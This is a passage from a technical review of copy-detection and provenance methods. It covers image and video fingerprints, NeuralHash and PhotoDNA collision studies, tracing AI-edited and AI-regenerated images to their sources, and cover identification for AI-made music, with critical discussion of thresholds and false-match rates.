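The video registry has only 443 clips, and the authors edited 120 of them and searched for the originals. Averaging SSCD's embeddings over the frames of a clip put the right clip first 96% of the time, and the same method with DINOv2-S reached 95%. Both still worked on clips cropped to half the width and height, where the frame-by-frame version of PDQ scored zero. But at the calibrated threshold they detected only 54% and 55% of edited clips, fewer than the 65% that the ISCC Video-Code detected. Clips from the same film have similar averages, so the threshold had to be higher to distinguish them.

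These percentages are rough because the video thresholds are based on only 20 unregistered clips. The ISCC code was better at detection but also produced more false matches, 6.8% against 3.6% for the averaged SSCD embeddings, though there were too few clips to establish that difference. Even with this uncertainty, every method clearly did poorly when a registered clip played in a small window over another video, and none ranked it first more than 20% of the time.

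### When recoloured designs count as different works

Image detection depended less on the choice of fingerprint than on whether near copies were removed before scoring. Online catalogues reuse designs, such as one piece of artwork on cases for several phone models or one ring with several stones. Kazempourradi and colleagues first removed 6,015 distractors and 486 unregistered test photographs that were near copies of registered pictures or of each other. They then repeated the evaluation without removing them, so a match between two colours of one phone case counted as false.

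| Method | Detected at the 1% threshold, near copies removed | Detected at the 1% threshold, near copies left in |
|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 76.2% | 21.3% |
| SSCD | 72.5% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B | 65.3% | 20.1% |
| PDQ | 49.5% | 21.4% |
| pHash, 256 bits | 49.4% | 0% |

With the near copies left in, detection fell to between 17% and 24% for every retested method except the 256-bit pHash, which had no usable threshold. The right original still ranked first about as often as before. But some unregistered pictures now resembled a registered design almost perfectly, and a threshold high enough to reject them also rejected most edited copies. The audio test had a milder version of this problem because the music archive lists some recordings twice. Accounting for the duplicates raised Chromaprint's detection rate from 36% to 70%.

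The cleanup also affects which method looks best. It treated two pictures as near copies if PDQ, SSCD or DINOv2-B gave them a very high similarity, which removed the pairs that would have caused those three methods the most trouble. When two of the three had to agree, SSCD's detection at the 10⁻⁷ rate fell from 71.2% to 51.2%, while PDQ's fell only from 49.5% to 47.1%, so SSCD's lead shrank from 22 points to 4. Learned fingerprints find more edited copies than hashes do, but they also link more variants of the same design.

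A direct test gave the same result. Its searches used 1,000 other photographs of registered products, such as the same lamp from another angle. SSCD wrongly matched these to the registered photograph 0.7% of the time, the highest rate of any method. But 54 of the photographs turned out to be recoloured or rearranged versions of the registered photograph. SSCD matched these in 139 of 216 searches, DINOv2-S in 96 and PDQ in 31.

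### Why checking the geometry did not help

A common remedy for false matches is to compare the two pictures in detail after their fingerprints suggest a match. The paper used SIFT, a method that finds distinctive points in an image, and then searched for a single shift, turn or stretch that would line up the points in the two pictures. Photographs of different objects should have few points that line up. If the check worked well, an engineer could loosen the fingerprint threshold to find more copies and use the check to reject the extra false matches.

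DINOv2-S alone detected 61.2% of edited copies and falsely matched 180 of 26,820 unregistered queries. Also requiring 12 agreeing points cut the false matches to 104 and lowered detection only slightly, to 60.4%, which is a worthwhile trade for a service that mainly wants to avoid false matches. With the fingerprint threshold loosened to a pair-level rate of 10⁻⁴, the same 12-point rule detected 79.3% of copies but let through 4,390 false matches. Bringing false matches in the calibration set back to their original number required 266 agreeing points, which reduced detection to 26.8%.

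The remaining false matches were mostly between variants of one design, such as two phone cases with the same artwork, which lines up almost perfectly. A geometric check can confirm that two pictures share content, but not that they are the same registered item. The same limit would presumably apply to an AI edit that keeps most of a design and changes its colours.

### NeuralHash collisions among faces

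Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for clearly false matches between photographs that no one had altered to cause them. A match between two colours of one phone case, by contrast, could be defended as correct. They took 202,599 photographs without people from the PASS dataset and the same number of celebrity portraits from CelebA, a standard face dataset. They also made four blurred versions of the portraits, since people who share abuse images may blur faces to hide an identity.

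They extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone and computed its 96-bit value for every image. When two images had identical values, they inspected the pair by eye and counted it as a false match only if the pictures clearly differed in content, structure or colour.

If each of the 96 bits were a fair and independent coin toss, the first collision would come after about 2⁴⁸ images, or 280 trillion. The exponent is half of 96 because any two images can collide, and N images form about N²/2 pairs. Among the unblurred faces, the first collision came after about 2¹⁶ images, or 66,000.

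| Photographs | Images expected before a collision, given uneven bits | Images hashed before the first collision | Collisions among 202,599 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 2⁴⁷·⁸ | None found | 0 |
| Faces | 2⁴³·⁵ | 2¹⁶·¹ (70,000) | 12 |
| Faces, light blur | 2⁴¹·¹ | 2¹⁵·² (38,000) | 12 |
| Faces, only the face blurred | 2³⁸·⁹ | 2¹⁶·¹ (70,000) | 6 |
| Faces, medium blur | 2³⁷·⁵ | 2¹²·⁶ (6,200) | 126 |
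| Faces, heavy blur | 2³⁴·¹ | 2¹¹·⁶ (3,100) | 270 |

The second column accounts for the uneven bits described earlier, but not for the dependence between them. For unblurred faces, the unevenness lowers the expected number only from 2⁴⁸ to 2⁴³·⁵, so most of the gap must come from dependence. Portraits share a layout, with a head in the middle and hair above it, and a feature that sets one bit tends to set others too. Blur removes much of the detail that distinguishes portraits. In the most heavily blurred set, up to five different pictures shared the same value.

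Tests on general photographs had not revealed this. In the Flickr collection that McKeown and Buchanan used, no more than five of about a million pictures shared any one NeuralHash value, and they concluded that NeuralHash separates unrelated images well. Two weaker hashes in their test produced far more collisions. A wavelet-based hash gave the same value to 5,527 photographs, and three values of a colour-based hash covered more than 60,000. An engineer who relied on these results would have rejected those two and kept NeuralHash, which was a reasonable choice for holiday pictures but not for portraits.

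Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that Apple reproduced all of the NeuralHash results. Apple had already replaced the model on its Macs without explanation around the end of 2023. The newer version also produced 12 collisions among unblurred faces and more than 1,000 among heavily blurred ones.

### PhotoDNA and the claim of one in 50 billion

Microsoft keeps PhotoDNA's method secret, so Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran leaked code. They state that their results hold for the version now in use. One pair of different faces, with a distance of 144, matched at a distance limit of 150, and 32 pairs matched at a limit of 175. A 2023 analysis by Steinebach, by contrast, had found no false matches below 200.

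The paper concludes that PhotoDNA does not meet the rate of one false match in 50 billion that the European Commission has repeated. How far the evidence supports this depends on what the rate applies to, which is ambiguous, as noted earlier. If it applies to each comparison, the 20.5 billion pairs among the portraits should produce 0.4 false matches on average, so the single one found at the limit of 150 would not be surprising. The 32 found at the limit of 175 would be about 80 times the expected number.

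If the rate applies to each image, the claim fails at both limits, because two of about 200,000 images matched something they should not have. That reading has some support, because Microsoft, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and PhotoDNA's co-developer Farid drew up a requirement in 2008 that the chance of misclassifying "an image" be no more than that rate. However, the requirement doesn't give the size of the registry, which is needed to define a per-image rate.

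### Missed matches and the limits of the collision study

The same experiment also tested for the opposite error, missed matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found at least 4,629 CelebA portraits that duplicate or closely resemble another one and so should match it. NeuralHash gave identical values for only 1,559 of them, missing about two-thirds. When only the faces were blurred, it missed more than three-quarters. PhotoDNA did better, missing 18% to 24%, as reported earlier. That is still short of the 2008 requirement of at least 99% correct detection, which earlier researchers had reported that PhotoDNA meets.

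Part of this disagreement probably comes from different definitions of a copy. The 4,629 portraits include identical files and pictures with a different colour filter, but also separate photographs in which a celebrity holds nearly the same pose. If copies must come from the same source image, a system is right not to match two such photographs. Research on ordinary processing has a narrower scope. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, for example, weighs how well the hash withstands standard operations on an image against the risk of a collision with a different one. PhotoDNA could pass nearly all tests of that kind and still miss many of the CelebA pairs.

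The NeuralHash figures also count only identical hashes as matches, whereas Apple's documents indicate that its planned system would have accepted close ones too. That would have reduced missed matches but added false ones. Apple's engineers have said publicly that the system would have flagged an account only after about 30 matching images, with further checks before any report. A few false matches would therefore rarely have led to a flagged account, unless a person's photographs tended to produce false matches together, as many portraits of one face might.

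The researchers asked organisations that hold real abuse material for a test on it, but none had agreed by the time the paper was submitted. CelebA is a narrow substitute. Most of its pictures are frontal portraits of celebrities, and more than 70% show white people. The researchers acknowledge that error rates could be lower on more varied photographs. CelebA also contains no AI-generated portraits, so it cannot be used to infer how often generated faces collide. They may collide more often than photographed faces if they resemble one another more.

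## Experiments with AI-edited and AI-regenerated images

Researchers have tested pictures redrawn by AI models, which the 2026 soft-binding benchmark did not cover, by running pictures through image generators and trying to trace the output to its source. Copy detectors built for ordinary edits usually fail to find the source. Specialised methods find it far more often, but most of the experiments barely test for false matches with works in the same style or of the same subject, which are the most likely to cause a wrong accusation.

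### Three routes to a near copy

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that software adds to captioned pictures during training. To generate a picture from a text prompt, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. Most diffusion models work on a latent, a compressed version of the picture that an encoder network produces and a decoder turns back into pixels.

To rebuild an existing picture, a user adds only some noise to its latent and lets the model remove it under the guidance of a prompt. *Generalizable Origin Identification for Text-Guided Image-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) works out how far a single round of this moves the latent:

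shift = √((1 − a) ÷ a) × (added noise − predicted noise)

Here a falls from 1, when the latent has no noise, towards 0, when it is all noise. The multiplier rises from 1/3 at a = 0.9 to 3 at a = 0.1, so the same error in the predicted noise moves the latent nine times as far at the higher noise level. Light noise mostly hides fine texture, so the model redraws surfaces but keeps the layout and broad colours. Heavy noise also hides the layout, so the prompt determines much more of the picture.

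An editing model follows an instruction about what to change. *EditTrack* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two elephants splashing in a waterhole, which a model turns into two rhinoceroses while keeping the setting, composition and style much the same. Some models, such as DiffEdit, first mark the region to change, while others, such as Step1X-Edit, work from the instruction alone.

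A model can also reproduce a picture from its training data when the user supplies only a prompt. The result may be almost identical to the training picture or keep only a recognisable subject. *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows a generated full-length image of the film character Groot next to an existing picture of only the face. Such a pair shares little that a fingerprint of the whole frame can match.

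### Finding the original of a rebuilt picture

In *Origin Identification for Text-Guided Image-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of AI-regenerated images. Their registry holds a million images from DISC21, a copy-detection dataset. They picked 5,000 of these as originals and had GPT-4o write a plausible prompt for each. Seven openly available diffusion models then each made a new version of every original, giving 35,000 queries.

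Existing detectors performed poorly. SSCD ranked the right original first for 12.5% of queries, compared with 93% for ordinary edits in the product-photograph benchmark, which had a registry a tenth of the size. DINOv2 did so for 3% of queries and CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, for 2%. The best existing method, AnyPattern, was designed for unfamiliar kinds of edit and reached 26%.

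The researchers then trained detectors on 100,000 original images and 20 AI-made versions of each. Stable Diffusion 2 made all the versions, so the training set had no images from the other six generators in the test.

| Method | Original ranked first, Stable Diffusion 2 | Original ranked first, six unseen generators |
|---|---|---|
| Image network trained on the versions | 83.2% | 46.5% |
| QAConv-GS, designed to carry over to new data | 74.9% | 72.3% |
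| Encoder output, no further training | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| Encoder output with a trained matrix | 86.6% | 84.5% |

The ordinary image network's success fell by almost half on generators it had not been trained on, because each generator has a recognisable style. In 96% of cases, a small classifier correctly identified which of the seven generators had made a picture. A detector trained on one generator's output therefore learns to recognise originals through that generator's style.

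The researchers' own method, in the last row, avoids much of this problem by using the encoder from Stable Diffusion 2. The encoder turns each picture into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which is then multiplied by a matrix trained to make the results for an original and its versions similar. The matrix emphasises combinations of numbers that change little when a model rebuilds a picture. QAConv-GS also generalised well, but it compares detailed feature maps instead of single vectors and took 875 times as long to match each pair.

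The six unseen generators are probably less varied than their number suggests. Four of them have encoders with the same measured similarity to that of Stable Diffusion 2, which suggests that they share one encoder. But the method also worked on the other two, Kandinsky-3 and Stable Diffusion 3, with a mean average precision of 0.857 for each. Mean average precision here is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the true original. The scores for all seven generators ranged from 0.815 to 0.903. Later processing had little effect. The strongest blur lowered the average score for unseen generators by 3.7 percentage points, and the strongest JPEG compression by 0.3.

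The paper also offers a proof that a suitable matrix exists and works for other generators. The proof assumes that the model predicts the added noise almost exactly, which makes the shift in the formula above nearly zero. This assumption is reasonable for light rebuilding, but a prompt changes a picture by pulling the predicted noise away from the added noise, so the assumption is weakest for the versions that look least like their source. The measured results are therefore better evidence than the proof. The researchers also exclude two popular tools from their theory: InstructPix2Pix, which edits images according to instructions, and IP-Adapter, which lets a picture serve as part of the prompt.

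The experiment measured how well the methods search a registry. Every query had its original in the registry, and the system only had to rank it above 999,999 other images, most of them unrelated. Because the experiment had no unregistered queries and no threshold for declaring a match, the 84.5% result doesn't show how often a platform would make false matches and accuse the wrong person.

### EditTrack, a test for a suspected pair

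EditTrack starts later in an investigation, when someone already suspects that one picture came from another. An artist might have found a cat picture that looks like an edited version of their dog picture. Jiang and colleagues call the possible source the base image and test the pair in four steps:

1. BLIP-2, a captioning model, describes both pictures, and the software combines the two captions into an editing prompt.
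2. Each of five candidate editors applies this prompt to the base image and also to the suspicious image, which produces ten new pictures.
3. Six measures compare each new picture with the suspicious image. Structural distance and pHash compare layout, CLIP and LPIPS compare content and appearance as neural networks represent them, and two histogram measures compare the distribution of colours.
4. A small neural network takes the resulting 60 scores and either names one of the five editors or concludes that the suspicious image did not come from the base.

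The method relies on each AI editor giving fairly consistent results. If Step1X-Edit made the cat picture from the dog picture, it should produce nearly the same cat again, even from a slightly different prompt. It should also leave the cat picture almost unchanged, because the requested change is already there. Another editor would draw a different cat, and no editor should be able to produce the picture from an unrelated base. The investigator doesn't need the original prompt or access to the editors' inner workings.

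The researchers trained the classifier on 600 edited pairs and 600 false pairs. They tested it on 500 edited pairs, 100 each from DiffEdit, FireFlow, StableFlow, Step1X-Edit and EditAR. Half of the 500 came from Flickr photographs and half from WikiArt paintings. The test also included four sets of 100 false pairs. Three sets contained lookalikes: photographs of the same category of object, artworks in similar styles, and frames from the same video. The fourth paired AI-edited pictures with unrelated base images.

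| Method | Edited pairs detected | False matches, same category | False matches, similar art | False matches, same video | False matches, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditTrack | 98% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Simpler version of EditTrack | 99% | 3% | 41% | 39% | 0% |
| WAM watermark | 66% | 4% | 0% | 4% | 3% |
| GRE | 61% | 21% | 29% | 10% | 63% |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned | 98% | 88% | 97% | 91% | 99% |
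| Qwen2.5-VL, prompted | 10% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

EditTrack missed 11 of the 500 edited pairs, ten of which were edited with Step1X-Edit, and wrongly matched 4 of the 400 false pairs. It identified the right editor for 96% of the edited pairs. LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL are vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Neither was useful here because LLaVA answered yes to almost every pair and Qwen2.5-VL almost always answered no.

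GRE looks for traces of AI editing in the suspicious picture and ignores the base picture. It therefore wrongly matched 63% of the unrelated pairs, in which the suspicious picture was AI-edited but came from a different source. Even an accurate detector of AI-made images cannot establish which work an image came from.

The researchers hid a WAM watermark in each base image and counted it as found after editing if more than half of its bits were correct. This rule is lenient because random bits are correct half the time, but they still failed to find the watermark in a third of the edited pictures. The watermark partly survived several of the diffusion editors but failed completely with EditAR, which builds its output piece by piece instead of removing noise. An owner who relies on a watermark to trace copies could lose track of a picture after a single edit.

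EditTrack's 1% error rate applies to each pair of images compared, not to each query. Each comparison requires ten new pictures, so the method is too slow to run on a whole registry and would have to be used on a shortlist from an earlier search. If the shortlist contained 20 lookalikes, a 1% error rate would give an average of 0.2 false matches per query. The test had only 400 false pairs, so the true error rate could be as high as 2.5%.

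The error rate rose much further when the researchers left one editor, FireFlow, out of the training data and added a rule to catch edits by unknown editors. Under this rule, EditTrack reported an edit by an unknown model if the classifier's top result was "not edited" but its confidence was below a threshold. EditTrack then detected 91% of FireFlow's edits, but it also matched 87 of the 400 false pairs, or 22%. The researchers had set the threshold to give a 10% error rate on false pairs held back from training. At 22%, an artist who checked 20 similar but independent works would get about four false matches. New editors appear every few months, so an investigator would probably face an error rate closer to 22% than to 1%.

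### How the choice of false pairs changes the result

The simpler version of EditTrack in the table uses a yes-or-no classifier that considers one editor's pictures at a time. It matched none of the unrelated pairs and detected slightly more edits than the full method, so it would have seemed better if Jiang and colleagues had tested only unrelated pictures. But it was wrong 41% of the time on artworks in similar styles. Artists would mostly be comparing such works, because they have little reason to suspect a picture that looks nothing like their own.

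Even EditTrack's harder pairs leave out the important case where somebody else independently uses the same editor to make a picture of the same subject in a similar style. In the three lookalike sets, no AI model had edited the suspicious picture, and in the fourth set an AI model had edited it but it did not resemble the base. The classifier could therefore do well by checking whether one of the five editors had produced the picture and whether it looked like the base. An independently made picture of the kind left out would meet both conditions.

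Researchers could use material they already have to test whether a method detects derivation. They could take two photographs of one monument by different people, edit one with Step1X-Edit, and check whether the method wrongly identifies the edited image as derived from the other photograph. Such an error would suggest that the method relies on resemblance combined with traces of AI. Until someone runs this test, a positive result from EditTrack is good evidence that an image is not an ordinary lookalike, but much weaker evidence that it is not an AI-made one.

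The published tests also never swapped the two pictures in a pair. Unlike a similarity score, EditTrack treats the two pictures differently, so it might be able to tell an original from its edited version. If it can't, an imitator could present the edited picture as the base and have the original identified as the edited version.

### Comparing detectors with human judgement

For pictures generated from a prompt alone, there is often no record of which existing work, if any, influenced the result. Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore used human ratings. They matched real users' prompts with the titles of similar pictures in LAION-Aesthetics, a large web collection, and ran 40,000 of these prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ten trained labellers rated how much each generated picture replicated the existing one, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (totally). The dataset, D-Rep, has 36,000 pairs for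 training and 4,000 for testing.

These ratings measure only resemblance, because the labellers could not know whether Stable Diffusion 1.5 had learned from the existing picture. Low-rated pairs serve as the negatives. They are harder to distinguish from matches than random pairs are, because the two pictures have similar captions and often show the same kind of subject.

Ordinary copy detectors' scores matched the labellers' ratings poorly. The correlation with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, was 0.29 for SSCD, 0.39 for DINOv2 and 0.47 for GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI. Because SSCD's training covered only ordinary edits, it gave similarities between 0.04 and 0.16 to four sample pairs that people had rated as total replications. CLIP made the opposite error, giving a similarity of 0.78 to one pair with no replication.

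The researchers' own method, PDF-Embedding, represents each picture by six vectors, one for each rating. It compares the two pictures' vectors for each rating and predicts the rating whose vectors are most similar. Training spreads the correct answer over neighbouring ratings, so predicting 4 for a pair rated 3 is penalised less than predicting 0. This raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.56, from 0.38 when the same network was trained with only the exact rating as the correct answer.

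To test the method on unseen generators, the researchers collected 100 clear replications from each of six, including Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and SDXL. PDF-Embedding gave these pairs an average similarity between 0.79 and 0.83, almost the same as for Stable Diffusion 1.5, while SSCD's averages were between 0.17 and 0.30. But the test included only replications, so it doesn't show whether PDF-Embedding gives low scores to other pairs. A program that gave every pair a 1 would have achieved a perfect result. SLIP, a general vision-language embedding, averaged about 0.7 on the same pairs even though its scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ratings on D-Rep.

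### How the cut-off determines the copy rate

Researchers also use copy detectors to estimate how often a generator reproduces existing pictures. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) used SSCD to compare generated images with training images. The same group's follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), identified repeated training images as a likely cause of copying. Carlini and colleagues (2023) searched for memorised images by measuring pixel differences. SSCD and pixel comparison both work best for near duplicates, so they miss most copies that change the pose or framing.

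PDF-Embedding detects looser resemblances. The 2024 study used it to compare images from six generators with 12 million LAION-Aesthetics pictures, and counted a predicted rating of 4 or 5 as replication. Replication rates ranged from 10.9% for SDXL to 20.2% for Midjourney.

The choice of 4 as the cut-off has a large effect on such figures, as the human ratings in D-Rep show:

| Lowest rating that counts as a copy | Share of D-Rep pairs that are copies |
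|---|---|
| 5 | 7% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 1 | 84% |

The shares come from pairs chosen for their similar captions, so they are not copy rates for Stable Diffusion. But every row uses the same pictures and labellers, and lowering the cut-off from 5 to 4 more than triples the number of pairs counted as copies.

A larger collection also produces more chance matches, as a larger registry does. If unrelated pairs were rated 4 or more only once in 100 million comparisons, and these errors were independent, about 11% of generated pictures would still match at least one of the 12 million existing pictures by chance. That is as high as the whole rate reported for SDXL. A test set of 4,000 pairs is far too small to rule out such an error rate, and the study did not measure how many unrelated new pictures would match the collection.

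The researchers describe the false matches they found but don't report how many there were. Some pairs shared only common elements, such as grass, helmets or buildings, while others had a similar theme or style, such as two stylised portraits, but no copied content. The 10% to 20% range is therefore best read as the share of outputs for which the method finds a strong resemblance. The rates also don't support a ranking of the generators, because the pictures came from different sources. Midjourney's came from its users' own prompts, DALL·E 2's from a public gallery, and SDXL's from prompts in a research dataset.

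A more recent method, described in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (Chen, Vice and colleagues, 2026), combines three embeddings, for local detail, general content and texture, into a single vector. It counts a generated picture as a copy if its cosine similarity to a training picture is above 0.938. A second score, with a cut-off of 0.970, then separates near duplicates from "style copies", which keep a picture's overall look but change its objects or their arrangement.

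With this method, Chen and colleagues report copy rates of 7.4% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 5.3% for an older diffusion model. Their proposed remedy, training a model on varied captions, gave a rate of 2.6%. They used a collection of about 10,000 training pictures and note that rates in real use are probably higher. These rates include style copies, which made up about 200 of the roughly 225 copies in the test set. Counting only near duplicates would presumably give a much lower rate.

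The cut-off of 0.938 rests on little evidence. The researchers chose it because it gave the highest accuracy on about 200 copied and 1,000 uncopied pairs that they had put together themselves. Each uncopied pair contained a generated picture and a training picture chosen at random from the same class. Such pairs are harder to tell from copies than pairs of unrelated pictures, but easier than a generated picture paired with its closest lookalikes in a collection, which are the pictures a search returns. For one generated picture, the five best candidates scored 0.959, 0.878, 0.868, 0.859 and 0.850. Only the first counts as a copy at the chosen cut-off, whereas the first four would count at a cut-off of 0.855.

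Copies can also drop below the cut-off after simple changes. Chen and colleagues altered a generated picture in ten ways and measured its similarity to the matching training picture. The similarity started at 0.974 but fell to 0.886 after a horizontal flip and to 0.748 after a tenth of the picture was covered. Seven of the ten alterations took it below the cut-off of 0.938, so the system would no longer have called the picture a copy. Chen and colleagues describe the similarity as stable, and it fell less than it did with older measures, but with such a high cut-off even a small fall can reverse the decision.

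### Vision-language models as judges

A similarity score does not show what two pictures have in common. *CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses vision-language models to imitate a test that US courts apply in copyright cases. One model breaks each picture down into elements such as composition, colours and theme. Another discards elements that copyright does not protect, such as generic ideas and common patterns. Three more models compare what is left, and each gives a score between 0 and 1 with reasons. They then read each other's answers and revise their own for up to five rounds, and a final model makes a decision based on their answers.

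GPT-4o fills all of these roles by default. The comparing models also receive sample pairs with human scores, three from each of the six D-Rep levels, so that their scores follow the same scale. The discarding step addresses the problem Wang and colleagues found with grass and helmets, because a model can recognise when two pictures share a common object but nothing original.

The researchers tested CopyJudge on the 4,000 D-Rep test pairs and counted a human rating of 4 or more as infringement. They report that it performed about as well as the best existing methods and generalized better to different kinds of infringement. For each method, they used the cut-off with the highest F1 score, which balances missed copies against false matches. If they chose the cut-offs using the test pairs, the results are somewhat better than a user could expect on new images.

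Agreement with people on D-Rep is also easy to overstate. About three-quarters of its pairs have ratings below 4, so a judge that never found infringement would agree with the human verdict about 75% of the time. The human ratings are also uncertain, because each labeller could not decide on about 600 of 4,000 pairs on average, and the group settled those by vote. GPT-4V, an early model asked a single question, reached a correlation of only 0.47 with the human ratings. GPT-4o with examples and a debate should do better.

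CopyJudge's other test has harder negatives. Liu and colleagues chose ten cartoon characters and ten famous artworks and generated pictures of them with three models. For each subject and model, they picked one picture that they considered infringing and one that they did not. The 60 negatives therefore show the same subjects as the positives, so this is one of the few tests that a judge cannot pass just by recognising the subject. However, they chose the pictures by hand and may have preferred clear cases to borderline ones. Even a judge that made no mistakes on 60 such negatives could have an underlying false-match rate of up to 6%.

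CopyJudge also judges only whether two pictures are substantially similar. As Liu and colleagues note, copyright infringement also requires that the maker had access to the earlier work, which CopyJudge does not examine. Nearly identical characters drawn independently by two artists could therefore score as high as an original and its copy. Cost also limits CopyJudge's use. Wang and colleagues estimated that comparing one picture with a million others through GPT-4V would cost about $7,800, and CopyJudge needs several model calls for each pair. Prices have changed since then, but a platform could still afford to run CopyJudge only on a shortlist from a fingerprint search.

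## Experiments with AI-made versions of songs and voices

A registered song contains several things that a system can match separately. The recording is one performance, stored in a file. The composition is the melody, harmony and words, which anyone can perform. The voice is the sound of a particular singer, whatever the song. Style is looser and includes the instruments, rhythms and production habits that many musicians share.

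Suppose a singer registers a ballad that she wrote and recorded with a guitarist. Generative models could imitate it in at least four ways:

| New track | Her recording | Her composition | Her voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cover with a new singer and band | No | Yes | No |
| Her track with another singer's cloned voice in place of hers | Guitar only | Yes | No |
| A different song sung by a clone of her voice | No | No | Imitated |
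| A new song "in the style of" the ballad | No | No | No |

A recording fingerprint like Shazam's should find only the track that keeps the guitar recording. Finding the AI cover requires a method that compares compositions, and finding the clone of her voice requires one that compares singers. A match on style alone would be poor evidence of copying, because many musicians work in the same style.

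### How cover identification works

Cover identification, also called version identification, searches for other performances of the same composition. A simple method writes the melody as steps between notes. The notes C C G G A A G become 0, +7, 0, +2, 0, −2 semitones, and the same tune starting on D gives the same steps. Software then aligns two such sequences, allowing for extra or missing notes. *Contrasting statistical patterns in melodic and molecular evolution reveal distinctive constraints* (McBride and Fitch, 2026) compared traditional tunes by pitch alone, using a tool built for protein sequences, and found 71% of related pairs in an Irish collection and 42% in a Dutch one. Most of the missed pairs had become too different to match.

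Newer systems such as CLEWS, a neural network developed partly at Sony AI, work from the audio:

1. The software computes a constant-Q transform, a chart of energy over time whose rows follow musical pitch, often with 12 rows to the octave. Raising a song by two semitones moves everything up by two rows. On an ordinary spectrogram, the same change moves high notes further than low ones.
2. It cuts the chart into overlapping segments of about 20 seconds, and the network turns each segment into an embedding of 1,024 numbers.
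3. During training, the network sees different performances of the same song and learns to give them similar embeddings. Engineers also shift the key and stretch the tempo of the examples, so that the network learns to ignore both.
4. To search, the software compares the query's segments with those in the registry and ranks each track by its closest segments.

A recording fingerprint is trained in the opposite way, on damaged copies of one performance, so it learns to preserve the details that distinguish that performance from others. Araz, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Music Identification for Tracks and Versions*, measured the difference on a database of about 116,000 tracks. They used ten-second excerpts to search for exact recordings and whole tracks to search for other versions. They scored the version searches by mean average precision, which reaches 1 if every version of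 a song ranks above every other track.

| Method | Built to match | Exact recording ranked first | Score for finding other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMFP | Recordings | 97.4% | 0.010 |
| CLAP | Sounds and descriptions | 84.5% | 0.019 |
| CLEWS | Compositions | 78.0% | 0.628 |
| Fish | Both | 83.7% | 0.687 |

NMFP, the most successful audio fingerprint in the soft-binding benchmark, is nearly useless for finding covers. The cover systems are weaker at identifying the exact recording, often because they return another version of the right song. In a smaller test, Fish ranked some version of the song first for 98% of excerpts but the exact recording first for only 92%. A platform that pays the owners of recordings would therefore need a fingerprint as well as a cover system.

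How well a system recognizes covers also depends on its training material. Hachmeier, Araz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Version Identification in the Wild*, collected 1.1 million versions, including amateur performances and reaction videos, because networks trained on official releases do worse on such uploads. CLEWS, which was first trained on official releases, matched these uploads better after further training on the collection. AI-made covers also differ from official releases.

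### Cover identification on AI-made versions

*Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem* (Koutsikos, Prokopiou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on AI-made music. The test used three open generators to remake 1,219 excerpts, each 20 seconds long, from songs involved in 70 real plagiarism allegations. MusicGen follows the pitches in the excerpt, AudioLDM 2 is guided by its overall sound, and MGE-LDM keeps one part, such as the bass, and generates the rest. The text prompts specified unrelated styles, so any remaining similarity had to come from the audio.

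The researchers first applied a single distance threshold to CLEWS embeddings. They then trained a classifier on the separate differences in 512 of the embedding's 1,024 numbers and on some summary measures.

| Version compared with the original excerpt | Detected by CLEWS threshold | Detected by trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original with altered pitch or tempo | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Alleged human plagiarism | 30.6% | 86.5% |
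| AI version | 15.0% | 56.5% |
| AI version with altered pitch or tempo | 10.3% | 50.0% |

The classifier finds far more AI versions, but it also makes more false matches. Across all categories, the share of reported matches that were correct fell from 92.8% to 84.2%. The test included 236,964 unrelated pairs, so these figures imply that the threshold falsely matched about 1% of unrelated pairs and the classifier about 6%. Two-thirds of the unrelated pairs were chosen for their similar CLEWS embeddings, so false matches should be rarer among random pairs. But even a rate of 0.001% would give ten false matches per query in a registry of a million excerpts. Koutsikos and colleagues recommend the method only for selecting cases for expert review.

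The 15% detection rate may also understate what CLEWS can do. The researchers counted every output as a derived version because a generator received the original as input, and they report no listening test to check that the tune survived. Some missed matches may be excerpts in which no listener would recognise the song. *A Diagnostic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Cover Songs* (2026) is more careful on this point. It uses five songs whose melody, chords and keys an evaluator could verify by hand, but its 30 AI covers are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

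The classifier's results, however, may overstate its ability. Koutsikos and colleagues trained and tested it on output from the same three generators, and in the image experiments a detector's success fell by almost half on unfamiliar generators. An early version also relied on a shortcut. Five yes-or-no features about the presence of vocals alone gave a better overall score than the final classifier. The researchers removed those features, but less obvious shortcuts could remain.

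Neither Koutsikos et al. nor Araz et al. ran a recording fingerprint on AI-made covers. NMFP scored 0.010 on human covers, so it would probably find almost no AI-made ones.

### How often generators reproduce training songs

A generator can also reproduce a song from its training data without receiving the recording as input. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) notes that few developers measure this, and that their results depend heavily on the detector they use.

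Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, tested a generator made by their company, Neutune, that produces single instrumental parts from reference audio. They generated 994 parts, half of them from inputs used in training, and searched the training data with four methods. Each method flagged roughly the closest 5% of parts. Three of the researchers then listened to all 171 flagged parts without knowing which method had flagged them.

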